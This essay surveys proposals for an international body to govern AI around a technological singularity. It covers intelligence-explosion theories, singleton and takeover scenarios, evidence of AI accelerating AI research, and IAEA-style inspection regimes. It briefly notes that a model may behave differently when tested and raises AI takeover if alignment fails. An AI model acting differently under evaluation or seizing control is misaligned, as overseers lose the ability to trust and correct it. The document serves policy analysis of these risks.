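# A global body to govern AI after a singularity, and the difficulty of forecasting when one would come

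## The singularity and the idea of a central body

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period when AI-driven change becomes so fast that nobody living before it can foresee what comes after. Writers most often explain it by an intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to produce better AI, which then speeds up the research further. Nobody has yet shown that this is happening. Even so, some researchers, governments and AI companies want a central body, a single international organisation with authority over advanced AI. Some of them think it would have to govern far more than AI if a singularity came.

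In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which many leading researchers signed. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed steps towards governing AI globally and presented them as a response to the statement. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) object that Guterres treated the statement as the verdict of "experts", when experts disagree about whether AI will transform society at all, let alone destroy it.

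Writers disagree about what the main terms mean. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, but Fisher and Severini require only that it match or surpass people "across a range of different tasks", which is much less demanding. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a higher threshold in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), requiring a system more capable than large organisations of people. A central body would be such an organisation, so a superintelligence by their definition could be more capable than the body governing it.

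### Three senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, "singularity" can mean a point at which a quantity grows without bound. The word is used much more broadly in discussions of technology, and Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the main ones into three schools: accelerating change, an event horizon and an intelligence explosion.

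The oldest idea of the singularity is accelerating change. Fisher and Severini trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 took the doubling rate of coal extraction as a sign of a general "Law of Acceleration" and later expected the curve of progress to become vertical by 2025. The word "singularity" entered the discussion with the mathematician John von Neumann. In an obituary of his friend, *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about technology speeding up until it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in one sentence, so the phrase may be his own, and the sentence doesn't mention thinking machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later developed the idea most fully. He argued that each technology levels off in time but a faster-growing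 one succeeds it, and the whole series keeps growing exponentially.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

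The first step follows from the definition. The runaway also requires each improvement to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, a condition Yudkowsky explains by comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is below one, the gains die away. Much of the present argument about an explosion is about this number, though people seldom put it that way.

Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later worry about AI is about whether that condition would hold.

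The image of a horizon comes from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist. He first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The entry for "Singularity" in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the passage, which compares the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Vinge was partly complaining as a novelist that he could no longer write a believable story set more than a century ahead unless he put a nuclear war in between to slow things down.

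Ten years later, Vinge (1993) developed the image into an argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium. He said the cause would be the creation of intelligence greater than human, which could come from superhuman computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He quoted both von Neumann and Good, but thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Good, in his view, had recognized the runaway growth in intelligence but had not followed it to its worst consequence, that such a machine would be nobody's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge's singularity combines two of Yudkowsky's schools, since he expected the new minds to produce still smarter ones at ever shorter intervals.

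### Why the sense matters

Yudkowsky mainly argued that the three ideas support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. In the strong form of accelerating change, progress follows smooth curves that a careful forecaster can use to predict dates. Under the strong horizon thesis, no one can predict what happens after the first superhuman mind appears, because predicting its actions would take a mind at least as capable. In a strong intelligence explosion, progress leaves the old curve altogether. Anyone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 has therefore rejected two of the three theories.

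Each view of the singularity would give a central body something different to govern. Accelerating change offers no single event. The trouble would be a widening gap between the pace of technology and the pace of law across the whole economy, and a forecaster would have to say in which year the gap became intolerable. On the horizon view, the event is the arrival of the first mind smarter than any person, and the body's founders would have to write its rules beforehand for a world they could not picture. An intelligence explosion would start inside the few organisations that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, once research there no longer depended on people. Inspectors could look for that if they were given access.

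How visible an intelligence explosion would be depends on its kind. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip design, or chip production. The software loop would probably come first, because training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory. If better software were enough on its own, the explosion could run in existing data centres and give few outward signs. An explosion that also needed new factories would be slower and hard to hide.

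The famous dates are ambiguous in the same way, because the forecasters were predicting different things. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil expects the singularity, which he understands as a fusion of human and machine intelligence, in the mid-2040s.

### Singletons and decisive advantage

"Singleton" is the usual word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the term and defines it this way in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005). The agency's powers would include preventing any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

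The definition leaves open who or what holds those powers. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, so world government in the ordinary sense is only one kind. Bostrom even counts a moral code, if everyone followed it and it enforced itself. A singleton could also contain many different kinds of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. All singletons can solve coordination problems that a world of independent powers cannot, and arms races are the clearest example.

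Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will end up in a singleton, but he acknowledges the danger of a bad one. A badly run country loses ground to its rivals, its people emigrate, and its reformers can copy better-run neighbours. A bad singleton would have no rivals or neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever.

Most of the central bodies now under discussion would fall well short of being a singleton. An inspectorate that a great power could defy or leave lacks the first power on Bostrom's list. A singleton might also come about without anyone founding one, through what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate the whole world.

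Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this might happen. Whoever builds AGI first has to decide whom it will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the project soon has superintelligence and its competitors do not. It might then automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The board would then be in effect the government of the world, even if it never intended to be, and could choose whether to give that power away.

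For this to happen, the explosion must be fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one project, and Forethought says that nobody knows whether it would be. A private company is the least likely candidate, since its own government could seize it. Rival states could threaten war, or withhold parts that chip-making depends on, until they got a share. Forethought published the note as work in progress and calls its policy conclusions weakly held. But if the scenario is even fairly plausible, the alternative to a central body may be a singleton that nobody voted for. Bostrom makes the related point that a singleton created in advance could share the benefits more equally.

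### Before, through and after

Proposals for a central body use similar terms but often cover quite different periods. Most describe a body that would act before a singularity. Such a body would deal with companies and governments much like today's, and it could use familiar tools such as inspections, licences and limits on computing power.

A body meant to guide the world through a singularity would have to make decisions while power was shifting, perhaps within months, towards whoever ran the best AI. Forethought proposes an explicitly temporary arrangement for this period. A coalition of democracies would govern the first AGI project under terms that expire after a fixed number of years, as the founding terms of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. The coalition would settle the permanent arrangement later, with the AI's help.

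Governing after a singularity is a third job. Superintelligence would already exist, the open questions would include who owns the resources of space, and the body might need powers close to those in Bostrom's definition. Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of fitness for another. For example, a body whose inspectors are good at counting chips may not be suited to allocating the resources of the solar system.

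There are four competing views on a central body to govern AI. Some people want international inspectors to check that frontier AI developers follow agreed safety rules, but would leave development to those developers. Others want a body to ban superintelligence everywhere. Vinge argued in 1993 that such a ban was hopeless because it would only ensure that someone else got there first. A third group wants states to build and govern the most powerful AI together. A fourth opposes any single body and would rather trust many states, companies and institutions to check one another.

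These camps disagree partly about whether anyone could make so powerful a body serve humanity's interest rather than its own, and partly about whether anyone can predict when the world would need it.

### How much AI research AI already does

The most direct evidence about when a singularity might come is the share of AI research that AI now does. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says that by May 2026 Claude was writing about 80% of the code the company merged into its software. That figure covers only writing code, and research also involves choosing what to try.

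A better measure appeared on 5 November 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic with access to confidential research, staff interviews and results from unreleased models. The Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV reported in *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* that METR found the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though it stressed that this share is uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the amount of calculation used to create a model) was not the cause. If these figures are right, the models would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle in the coming year. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly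 significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training a model.

AI is probably speeding up AI development at one leading company, with people still involved. But one jump in pace doesn't show that an explosion has begun, because an explosion requires the pace to keep rising as a result of its own effects. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical literature by Wen (2026), finds that some systems retain useful changes made to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next change. It finds no study yet that shows unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun" and that nobody knows at what point friction will slow it.

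Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts the evidence itself. He points out that Anthropic commissioned the METR study, that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, and that Anthropic was days away from a stock-market listing at a hoped-for value of $1.4 trillion. These facts do not make the estimate wrong. His most damaging point is that Anthropic redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence, on the ground that it might help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check the best available measurement of how close an intelligence explosion is, and neither could a central body without the power to demand such records.

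## What a global body would have to do after a singularity

A central body would need more than the power to demand records like those Anthropic redacted. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought list the decisions that an intelligence explosion would force on the world, many of which are not about AI itself. They call the most important ones grand challenges. A development counts as one if the way people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone works together for the best outcome.

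MacAskill and Moorhouse's list implies what a central body would have to do, though they do not design one. Most of its tasks would begin during an intelligence explosion and continue long after it. These tasks require five kinds of power, all of which international organisations already have in a limited form.

| Power | What it allows | An existing example and its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demanding records and inspecting sites | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material, in states that accept its safeguards |
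| Rule-making | Setting rules that bind members | The World Health Organization adopts health regulations, but members can opt out |
| Adjudication | Settling disputes | The International Court of Justice rules between states that accept its jurisdiction |
| Enforcement | Punishing or stopping violations | The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, unless a permanent member vetoes it |
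| Spending | Raising and distributing money | The World Bank lends to governments but cannot tax |

### The tasks and the powers they need

Limiting further AI development would require information, rules and enforcement. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest compulsory testing before release, which would also slow the fastest phase of an intelligence explosion. They say such rules would probably need international agreement, because otherwise countries that ignored them would gain an advantage.

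The UN already has a body that does a small part of this work. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries and published a preliminary report in July 2026. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the panel found that many countries cannot evaluate the most advanced systems for themselves. But the panel can only assess and publish, and has no right to enter a laboratory. It wrote in its report, quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, that the institutions needed for independent risk assessment "remain embryonic". McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that even this work can be non-political, since someone has to decide what counts as a risk. That objection would be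 much more serious for a body that could stop a project based on its findings.

A global body would need more intrusive inspections to control new weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one large aircraft hangar could hold a deadly drone the size of a large beetle for every person on Earth. Satellites can count missile silos but could not count drones stored indoors, so inspectors would need to enter ordinary buildings at short notice. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has inspectors, but the Biological Weapons Convention has none.

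There is not yet even a rule on autonomous weapons for inspectors to check compliance with. On 21 November 2026 a UN-backed conference in Geneva gave itself two more years to work out an agreement, and left open whether the agreement would be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states had called for negotiations in October. But the conference works by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

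A global body would also have to guard against coups that use automated armies and police. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI loyal to one leader would remove that check. A coup could also come from an insider who hid instructions in military software, or from a company that built its own robot army. The body would need to know whom each state's military AI obeys, and it would need rules about which orders such systems must refuse and a court to decide which side was the lawful government when two claimed to be. The African Union suspends members after coups, which somewhat reduces a new regime's standing but leaves its forces intact. Stopping an automated army would take a stronger force, and a body with such a force could seize power itself.

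Sharing income mainly requires the power to spend. If AI and robots can do nearly all work, most income goes to the owners of capital and land. There could be plenty to share, since technical progress at the last century's pace adds about 1% a year to average income, which multiplies it by 2.7 over a hundred years. National governments could redistribute what they could tax. But the UN panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. If profits go to the countries with the computers, most other states will have little to tax.

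The gap could also widen quickly. In a toy example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, each economy grows as e^(t²), so its growth rate rises over time, and one country is one period ahead of another. The leader's economy is about 2.7 times as large at the start, 20 times after one period and 150 times after two. A global body that wanted to offset this would need the power to compel revenue from the richest states. The European Union moves money between its members, but its budget is only about 1% of their combined income.

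A global body would have to set rules for claims on space, and establish a court to enforce them, before anyone got there to make a claim. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so industry in space could eventually become much larger than industry on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the first country or company to get there could come to dominate the others without attacking them or even making them poorer. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, but lawyers disagree about whether companies may own what they extract. The closest precedent for allocation is probably the International Seabed Authority, which the United States has never joined. It grants mining contracts on the deep ocean floor and is supposed to share the proceeds.

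The UN's outer space committee does much more modest work. According to WAM's *UAE reaffirms commitment to international cooperation, space sustainability at UN* (2026), one of its expert groups, which draws on 96 experts from 40 countries, is drafting recommendations on contact points for satellite operators and the exchange of orbital data. These are useful for avoiding collisions but would not help anyone decide who owns an asteroid.

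The last task is to decide the status of AI systems that may have moral standing, meaning their interests matter for their own sake. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, and developers have commercial reasons to mislead people about it. A company selling AI companions gains if they seem to have feelings, while one selling AI labour gains if its systems deny having any. The body would therefore need to do its own research, as well as having rules and a court.

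If AI systems had no rights, vast numbers of beings might suffer without legal protection. Giving each running copy one vote, however, would give political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour doing research first, and suggest some minimal standards, such as a sentient system being able to say that it wants to leave its circumstances. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from individuals and private organisations, but the drafters of its convention did not consider software.

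### The speed problem

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technical progress in under ten years. At ten times the usual rate, a treaty that took four years to negotiate would span forty years' worth of progress, as if diplomats had started talks in 1986, before the World Wide Web existed, and signed the treaty in 2026. The talks on autonomous weapons, which the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark counts as being in their fourteenth year, would span 140 years' worth. A scientific panel that reported annually would have to cover ten years' worth of progress in each report.

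Technology would speed up much more than people would. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to ordinary progress in a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis happening ten times faster. It would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real crisis, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

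The factor of ten comes from a model of how research effort turns into progress. Extra researchers help less and less, because they duplicate one another's work and because the easiest ideas are found first. In the model, the rate of progress rises with research effort to the power of 0.75, so a tenfold rate needs about 21.5 times the effort. Effort must then grow 40% a year to sustain that rate as ideas become harder to find. That is another 29-fold increase over ten years, for a total of roughly 620-fold. On the paper's conservative assumptions, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches the human total. The model then predicts more than 300 years of progress in ten years, and the four-year treaty would span more than 120 years of progress.

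The need for experiments and factories would slow this progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for that, but in a footnote they consider a harsher case, in which a growing share of the remaining research has to wait for experiments done one after another. The same ten-million-fold increase then barely speeds progress up tenfold, and they admit that their argument is no longer clear. But a much smaller speedup would still be a problem. At three times the normal rate, a four-year treaty process would span twelve years' worth of progress, and language models needed only about four years to go from barely coherent to fluent.

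International institutions have usually grown far more slowly than that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that countries built up their regulation of nuclear power over seventy years, and predicts that institutions for AI will take shape over "years and decades". If AI brings a series of transformations instead of a single one, as Genewein and colleagues think possible, one round of treaties would not be enough, because the body would have to keep rewriting its rules.

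A global body could try to slow AI development down. If that failed, it would be under heavy pressure to let AI make decisions for it, because only AI could draft rules, check compliance and settle disputes fast enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI negotiators that could study both sides' secrets and then forget everything except the deal, and "treaty bots" that would enforce an agreement between states that did not trust each other.

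Such systems could make possible agreements that can't be reached now. They could also keep enforcing an agreement after every party regretted it. Requiring human approval doesn't remove this difficulty, because the body would slow down to the officials' speed if they studied every decision properly, and approval would soon become a formality if they didn't.

Delegation also takes time to set up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which a superhuman AI runs a worldwide monitoring system. Even in that scenario, governments have to trust the system enough to accept it, and some of the research has to be done in sequence.

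### What can wait for superintelligence

Many people who expect superintelligence think the only urgent problem is alignment, making AI pursue the aims people intend. They reason that if alignment fails, AI will take over and the other problems will stop mattering, and that if it succeeds, superintelligence can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. They expect nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences to come late, so a central body would gain little from writing detailed rules for them now.

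Other problems would arise before superintelligence could help solve them. A group could take over a country with AI well short of superintelligence, and that group would control any superintelligence built later. New weapons could also come too early, and so could AI propaganda good enough to damage the public debate that every other decision depends on.

Sometimes the chance to deal with a problem comes well before the problem itself. States are setting precedents on autonomous weapons now, and these could last, as the Outer Space Treaty has for nearly sixty years with almost no changes. Leaders also take time to replace, and faster computers wouldn't bring elections forward, so a politician or chief executive in office when superintelligence arrives may have years left to serve.

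The most important early opportunity is an agreement to share power, made while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has this reason to share.

This works only if extra resources matter less to a state the more it already has. Suppose the value of resources to a state rises with the square root of its share. A state with an even chance of winning would then accept any guaranteed share above 25%, while a state 95% sure of winning would demand about 90%. A bargain remains possible as one side pulls ahead, but its terms get steadily worse for the other. The American lead in computing power suggests this has already begun. A state that mainly wants to dominate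 its rivals might refuse any bargain.

A central body could also deliberately postpone a decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement that nobody sends settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, at least not without wide approval. Nobody can catch a probe that is already travelling at close to the speed of light, and whoever settles a star system first may be able to hold it indefinitely. A temporary ban would leave open the question of who gets the stars until people had superintelligence to help them answer it. The body would still need the power to enforce the ban from the start.

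A global body could wait for a better science of consciousness before permanently settling the status of AI systems, but companies may create very large numbers of possibly conscious systems in the meantime. Provisional protections that lapse unless renewed seem most sensible, especially as early rights could also make it easier for AI to gain power.

### Whether one body has to do it all

None of this shows that a single organisation should have all these powers. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) ask which issues justify the burden of international cooperation. They look for harm that crosses borders, companies that can move to the country with the weakest rules, states that lack the capacity to govern AI alone, and systems that have to work together across borders.

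By those tests, new weapons clearly need international control, since an engineered pathogen can spread across borders. Limits on AI development do too, because developers can move abroad. Protection against coups is mostly a matter for each country's constitution, at least until a country's automated army threatens its neighbours. Income support falls in between, because a rich country can look after its own citizens but a poor one may have nothing to redistribute.

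The tasks that need international control may not all need the same body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that many researchers reject copying any one institution, and that several would combine functions from the IAEA, the UN's climate panel, the physics laboratory CERN and others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a very demanding regime in a single draft text, but says that in practice several agreements would probably divide up the work. Separate bodies can also check one another, and if one fails, the others can keep working.

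The argument for giving these tasks to one body is that they interfere with one another, so separate organisations could each make a reasonable rule and together produce a bad result. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of merging all AGI development into one project, which might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but would concentrate power. Similarly, giving AI systems rights might give them less reason to rebel, while ruling out some of the methods people use to control them.

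That requires coordination, but not necessarily one permanent organisation. One proposal is to hold a month-long convention at the start of an intelligence explosion to settle the main treaties together. A space registry and a weapons inspectorate could then operate separately for years. Limits on AI development are harder to handle separately, because they determine how much time the other bodies have to do their work.

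## The case for an international inspectorate

The least drastic way to limit AI development is to let companies and states keep building AI while an international body checks how they do it. Supporters usually model this body on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspectorate would set safety standards, send inspectors to the leading developers and warn governments when it found something dangerous. Almost all supporters have the years before a singularity in mind, and few discuss what the inspectorate would do afterwards.

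### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA's inspection system, known as safeguards, is meant to detect whether a state is diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It depends on the fact that nobody can make a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both scarce, hard to produce and fairly easy to measure.

The process starts with a declaration. A state with a full safeguards agreement tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how its plants are laid out. Each plant then keeps accounts, much as a bank does, and the agency uses them to calculate the "material unaccounted for":

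material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error, so the agency checks whether errors could explain the gap. It focuses most on gaps that approach a "significant quantity", roughly enough material to make one bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). This works well for a small store. But a plant that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and measured it to within 1%, could lose 80 kilograms without the accounts clearly showing it.

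Inspectors therefore also visit sites, where they count fuel, take samples and check the seals and cameras they left last time. For decades they went mainly to declared sites, and in the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly in buildings near the ones they were inspecting. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered states an additional agreement that lets inspectors ask for access to other places, usually at a day's notice.

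If the inspectors find a violation, the agency's Director General reports it to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can tell the state to correct the violation, and it reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which decides on any punishment.

North Korea shows that inspectors can detect a violation even if the response to it fails. In 1992 the inspectors' samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused to show them two other sites, and the Board reported it to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council asked North Korea to cooperate but did not impose broad sanctions until the country tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

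### What would replace uranium

An AI inspectorate could track computing power, the closest substitute for the nuclear material that nuclear inspectors count. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, come from very few factories and fill large buildings. Inspection would involve three steps, each harder than its nuclear equivalent. A developer would declare its data centres and planned training runs, inspectors would compare those plans with records of what the chips had done, and testers would examine the finished model.

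| Nuclear safeguards | Closest equivalent for AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips and the training compute they supply | Most chips do ordinary work, and better algorithms get more out of the same compute |
| A significant quantity | A threshold of compute or measured ability | Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs |
| Material unaccounted for | Chip use that the declared training runs do not explain | The same chips also serve customers, which could hide a training run |
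| Theft of material | Copying a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned | The original stays in place, so nothing goes missing |
| Laboratory samples | Tests of the model's abilities and behaviour | A model may behave differently in a test |

The threshold is difficult to set as a number. Christoph (2024), in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, proposes a UN body that would track compute, inspect facilities and enforce a moratorium on unauthorised AGI projects. He gives 1,000 petaflop-days of training, or about 8.6 × 10²² operations, as one of the thresholds that define AGI development. OpenAI's GPT-3 used more than three times as much in 2020, and hardly anyone would call it AGI. A treaty using that figure would now cover many harmless models.

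A more serious difference is which states must accept inspections. The IAEA's full inspections apply to states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their plants to offer for inspection. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, where most of the computing power is. Its main job would be comparable to inspecting the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, which the IAEA has never done.

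### How the proposal developed

The best-known version is *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI argued that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they could deploy a model. It would cover only projects above some threshold of capability or compute, and individual countries would decide questions such as what an AI may say. Companies could start by voluntarily following the rules the agency would probably set, and national governments could then enforce them.

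The UN's advisers were more cautious. Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. The advisers considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one yet, though they wrote that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They also found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, which is the main argument for working through the UN.

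A 2025 report for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the assembly's former presidents, went a little further. Its expert panel, chaired by the futurist Jerome Glenn, thought AGI might arrive within the decade. The panel asked for a special session of the assembly, an early-warning observatory, a certification system and a framework convention, but only for a feasibility study of an agency like the IAEA. It warned that AGI would be much more complicated to govern than nuclear energy.

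By July 2026, Chesterman and Hall, who had both been involved in the UN advisory body, were calling for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). The agency would maintain a global base of evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, help governments regulate, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. They say it would not be a world government for AI or license every model.

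Chesterman and Hall propose that a coalition of willing states begin without the United States and China, which could join later. Candidates include Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states. They argue that every government has the same difficulty with technology held by private companies, and that people are wrong to see China as the central obstacle. That is partly right, but the companies are mostly American or Chinese, and a company's own government is best placed to make it admit inspectors. Perhaps for this reason, the agency's listed tasks do not include inspection. The proposal is much easier to carry out than the one OpenAI made in 2023, but the agency would be much less like the IAEA.

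An essay in IPS Journal by a former chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suggests a way to make such a body's findings count. Under the OECD's convention against bribery, a technical team assesses each country, and members approve its report by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block it alone. The same rule would stop a government from single-handedly blocking a critical report on its own AI companies, though two governments could still agree to block each other's reports.

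### What the companies asked for in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI again supported a global body, to be led by the United States with China as a member, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information on risks and coordinate policy on high-risk deployments. Its reported functions do not include inspections or limits on deployment, which OpenAI's leaders had proposed three years earlier. China's membership is still important, because a body without China would miss one of the two countries it most needs to monitor.

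On 2 July Altman called in the *Financial Times* for a "simple framework", a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. Chesterman and Hall thought it better than leaving every country to improvise, but noted that Altman never mentioned the UN, which was days away from its first global meeting on AI governance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for slowing AI development until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its competitors. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general idea but did not help work out the details, according to *Can the United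 Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

Of anything in a company's plan, Amodei's evaluators come closest to resident inspectors, and the plan could start at once. But they would be there by invitation, as METR was when Anthropic redacted part of its evidence. An IAEA inspector has a legal right of access under a treaty and can report any refusal.

Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council on 23 September. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which relays the *Wall Street Journal*. Amodei suggested an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and evaluation systems to follow AI progress worldwide. Tony Oweke, who helped create the UN's AI bodies as an adviser to Kenya's mission, told Stokel-Walker that technology companies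 ask governments to band together but have "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses AI.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far agreed to talk, study and cooperate. No state has accepted an international right to inspect its AI developers.

The UN General Assembly created two permanent AI bodies in August 2025, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes the Dialogue's mandate as a platform to discuss cooperation and share good practice. More than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries came to its first session in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Oweke doesn't expect a scheduled review to offer a chance to strengthen either body before 2027 or 2028, though states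 can propose new resolutions at any time.

In September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on the 21st. The signatories ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They also want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

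Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Its powers would be much weaker than the IAEA's unless "enable verification" came to mean a right of entry. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

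The first 22 signatories were the President of the European Commission and leaders from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. Nine more countries joined soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, which would bring the total to 29 countries and the Commission. The United States and China had not signed by late October, and the Trump administration rejects global control of AI altogether.

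The follow-up has concentrated on incident reporting, the easiest part. The leaders discussed it at a virtual meeting in October, where Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, suggested that interested countries start with a pilot. He compared it to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries had asked for something firmer. Their proposed body would set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

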